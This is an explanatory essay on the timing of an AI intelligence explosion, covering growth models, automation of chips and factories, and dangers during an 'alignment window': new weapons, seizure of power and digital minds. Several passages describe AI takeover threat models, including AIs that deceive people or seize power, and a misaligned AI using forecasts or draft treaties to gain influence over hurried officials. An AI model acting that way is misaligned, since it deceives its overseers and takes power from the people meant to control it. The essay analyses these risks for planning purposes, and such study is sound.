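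Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in the order shown in the table. Chip research comes after software because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice inside specialist firms, and because AI has to test its ideas in the physical world. Factory work comes last because it needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

The delays make it unlikely that the chip loops would have much effect within seven months. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but at the recent pace of production they would need about a year to match the existing stock of AI chips. If the window lasts 17 months or longer, AI-designed chips could help end it.

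Robots could spread quickly once they work well. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot doing the job of a worker paid $50,000 a year could work about five times as many hours and pay for itself within six months. Factories would multiply more slowly. In their example, an automated factory takes two years to build a copy of itself, and three-quarters of factories are doing this at any time, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

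### A model of the whole economy

The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, combines software, chips and the rest of the economy. In the model, growth becomes explosive (it keeps accelerating) if technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to research. The technological feedback occurs because advances in one field make research in others more productive, and the economic feedback occurs because higher output pays for more research.

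Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, put the condition more simply: each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on three things:

- the share of income that goes to workers
- how quickly returns to research diminish in software, chips and other technology
- the share of tasks that AI does in each sector

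If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the economy's long-run growth rate doubles when that share reaches 8%, and growth becomes explosive at only 13%. Fairly little further automation would therefore turn faster growth into explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of goods and services.

The earlier figure of six years, for full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere, is the time until a "singularity", when output becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He also shows that it depends on the equation used. In the usual models, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, but with a slightly different equation, growth can accelerate forever without output ever becoming infinite. The six-year result is therefore better evidence that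 growth could become very fast within several years than for any particular date.

The six-year and 13% figures also leave out bottlenecks. The model's simplest version assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. If they do, each extra AI worker adds less than the last, and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues consider these bottlenecks important, though fast enough automation can offset them. They also say that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

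Economists disagree about how much AI will speed up change. Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, *The Great Inflection*, starts from the observation that many economists doubt the effect will be large. Epoch AI's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It defines explosive growth as growth about ten times as fast as today's, whether or not it continues to accelerate, which is a less demanding definition than the 2026 model's. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders called for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI, which at least suggests that the profession now takes the possibility seriously.

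### How much of this would fall inside the window?

The next table uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation to derive how many years' worth of ordinary technological progress AI would bring in periods shorter than a decade. The periods start when AI does as much research as all human researchers. The figures leave out physical delays.

| Time since AI matched human research effort | Effort grows fivefold a year | Effort grows 25-fold a year |
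| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| 17 months | 4 years | 10 years |
| 3 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| 5 years | 80 years | 260 years |

Even without physical delays, the century starts slowly, because research effort takes a while to grow far beyond the human level and technology improves only as that effort accumulates.

The first row is probably still too high for a seven-month alignment window, because the window starts earlier. In the example, full automation gives a company with 1,000 researchers the labour of 900,000 people, less than a tenth of the world's research workforce. Assuming steady growth, the company in the median simulation would pass the labour of ten million people after about four months, but most of its AIs would be used to improve AI.

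Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a "bumpy" scenario that could leave much more time for other upheavals. Software improves rapidly by about 3 orders of magnitude, then stalls until better chips and more factories arrive. That improvement equals about three years of AI progress. Under the seven-month estimate, people would lose control of AI after the same amount of progress. If people could control AI slightly more capable than that, they might spend years with AI close to the danger point while it transformed other technologies.

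In the "gradual" scenario, there is no software explosion, and AI progress starts at roughly its 2020–2024 pace. Three years of progress would then take up to three years, long enough for decades' worth of new technology to arrive. A deliberate slowdown would also allow time for this technology to arrive, unless it also limited what AI did in other fields.

### New weapons

MacAskill and Moorhouse call developments "grand challenges" if how we handle them would strongly affect how well the future goes. New weapons are among the most dangerous. Engineered pathogens could spread faster than natural ones and resist treatment. A single large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized drone for every living person. A much larger industrial base could also build far more nuclear weapons.

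These threats would probably arrive at different times. Biological weapons are the most likely to appear in a short window because they require knowledge more than factories. Drone armies need mass production, and much larger nuclear arsenals could come only after the industrial expansion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology, which could make many other weapons, to come late.

Defending against a pathogen depends more on manufacturing than attacking with one does. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors and building systems to detect new diseases. AI might design better versions in days, but people would still have to make and install them, which means much of this work has to happen before the window opens.

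The prospect of a new weapon can also cause a crisis before anyone has built it. A country that expected its rival to develop a working defence against nuclear missiles might attack first, while its own missiles could still get through. Governments could face such a decision within months of full automation, even if the defence were years away.

### Seizure of power by a small group

A group of people could probably take over with less capable AI than a misaligned AI would need to take over by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that AIs have an easier task if they are helping people who already hold some power. The risk of a human takeover should therefore arise while people can still control AI, however long that period lasts.

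Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI could replace them with systems that never do either. A company leader or someone inside the military might also plant hidden instructions in the AI that runs a country's weapons. Whoever took power in one of these ways would control any later superintelligence too, so it couldn't easily restore the balance of power.

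Progress on alignment doesn't remove the danger that someone uses AI to seize power, and could increase it, because a would-be dictator needs AI that reliably does what its owner wants. Developers also have to decide what AI should refuse to do, including whether it should help with an extreme but legal power grab. MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to settle such questions in advance.

The type of intelligence explosion affects who could seize power. A software explosion would mostly benefit whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms, probably one or a few American companies. If progress also required new chip designs, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some influence. An explosion that needed new factories could give China and the Gulf states a large role. A lead of a few months also matters more when AI improves faster, so the fastest explosion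 is the most likely to concentrate power, and it also leaves the least time for alignment.

### Digital minds

If AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, a company will face the question of how to treat them as soon as it runs thousands of AIs as researchers. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Companies have reasons to build AIs that act as if they had feelings, because customers like human-like companions, but they also have reasons to train AIs to deny having feelings. After such training, what an AI says about its feelings would be poor evidence of whether it has any.

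Alignment researchers monitor AIs, mislead them in tests and alter their goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that concern for AI welfare could rule out some of these methods. Letting AIs earn wages or hold property might give them less reason to deceive people or seize power, but more freedom could also make a takeover easier. If every running copy of an AI had a vote, for example, the AIs that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the political power.

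### What can wait for aligned AI?

The simplest argument for ignoring all these problems is that they won't matter if alignment fails and AI takes over, and that aligned superintelligence can solve them if alignment succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They think people needn't prepare much for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably come after AI that can help.

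They reject it for problems that arrive before such AI, or whose solutions need an early start. A seizure of power is clearly one of these problems, and engineered pathogens probably are too. Digital minds are a mixed case because better AI might help with the philosophy of consciousness, but early laws could be hard to change, and nobody could undo what AIs had already suffered.

Some agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources from superintelligence over a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one country has superintelligence, it has little reason to share. Treaties take years to negotiate and elections are years apart, so a government that waits for the alignment window to open may not have time for either.

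Countries could delay settling other star systems longer than the other upheavals if they agreed early not to start without broad international approval. A temporary ban would be enough, because aligned AI could help work out permanent rules later.

### Would these problems take effort away from alignment?

They would compete for AI labour, but that may cost alignment research surprisingly little. In the earlier example, an alignment team had AI labour equal to 90,000 people. If it lent a tenth of that to work on pathogens, coups and digital minds, its pace would fall by only about 3% with Forethought's exponents. The other problems would gain the labour of 9,000 people, a large number for fields as small as the study of digital minds. (Both figures are derived and assume that alignment keeps all its chips for experiments.)

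People's attention is much harder to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the decision had been needed within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

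The same leaders might have to approve new AI systems while dealing with a threatened coup or an outbreak. A government that discussed AI once a week would have about 30 meetings in a seven-month window. If other emergencies took up half of them, it would have about 15 left for decisions about alignment.

How to divide effort between preventing an AI takeover and working on other problems depends partly on how likely takeover is. A reader commenting on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put the chance at around 90% if companies build superintelligence, doubted that anyone could align it, and concluded that the other problems hardly matter until the world has stopped its development. Moorhouse replied by comparing someone who gives takeover a 60% chance with someone who gives it 1%. Work on preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second, but work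 on everything else is still about 40% as important.

Moorhouse is right that a fatal risk doesn't automatically deserve all the effort. But for someone who shares the reader's estimate, the same arithmetic makes preventing takeover nine times as important as everything else combined, if both kinds of work are equally tractable and neglected. That person should still want some protection against coups, because a group that seized an AI company could also abandon its safety work.

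### Could delays or AI advice ease the pressure?

Physical delays would help most if alignment research needed few experiments. AI could then make years' worth of progress on alignment while factories were still being planned and drug trials had barely begun. Regulation could delay the other technologies further. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this would last, since any country that waived its rules could outgrow the rest. But if the delay only had to last a few months or a year, ordinary permit requirements might be enough. They would do little to prevent a secret military project or a coup.

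AI could also help institutions cope by checking facts, forecasting the effects of policies and negotiating treaties. For example, two governments could let AI delegates exchange secrets, agree on a deal and then forget everything except the result. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But the same persuasive skill could spread falsehoods, or make people so suspicious that they ignored good advice.

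This kind of advice is risky during the alignment window because nobody yet knows whether the AI giving it is aligned. A misaligned AI could use a forecast or a draft treaty to gain influence, and hurried officials would struggle to notice. They could more safely rely on AI for answers they can check, such as a flaw in a proposed inspection scheme, than for judgements about whom to trust with power.

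Many officials might not get the advice in time anyway. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend changing procurement rules and training staff early. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that governments don't spend the first months arguing about whether it has begun.
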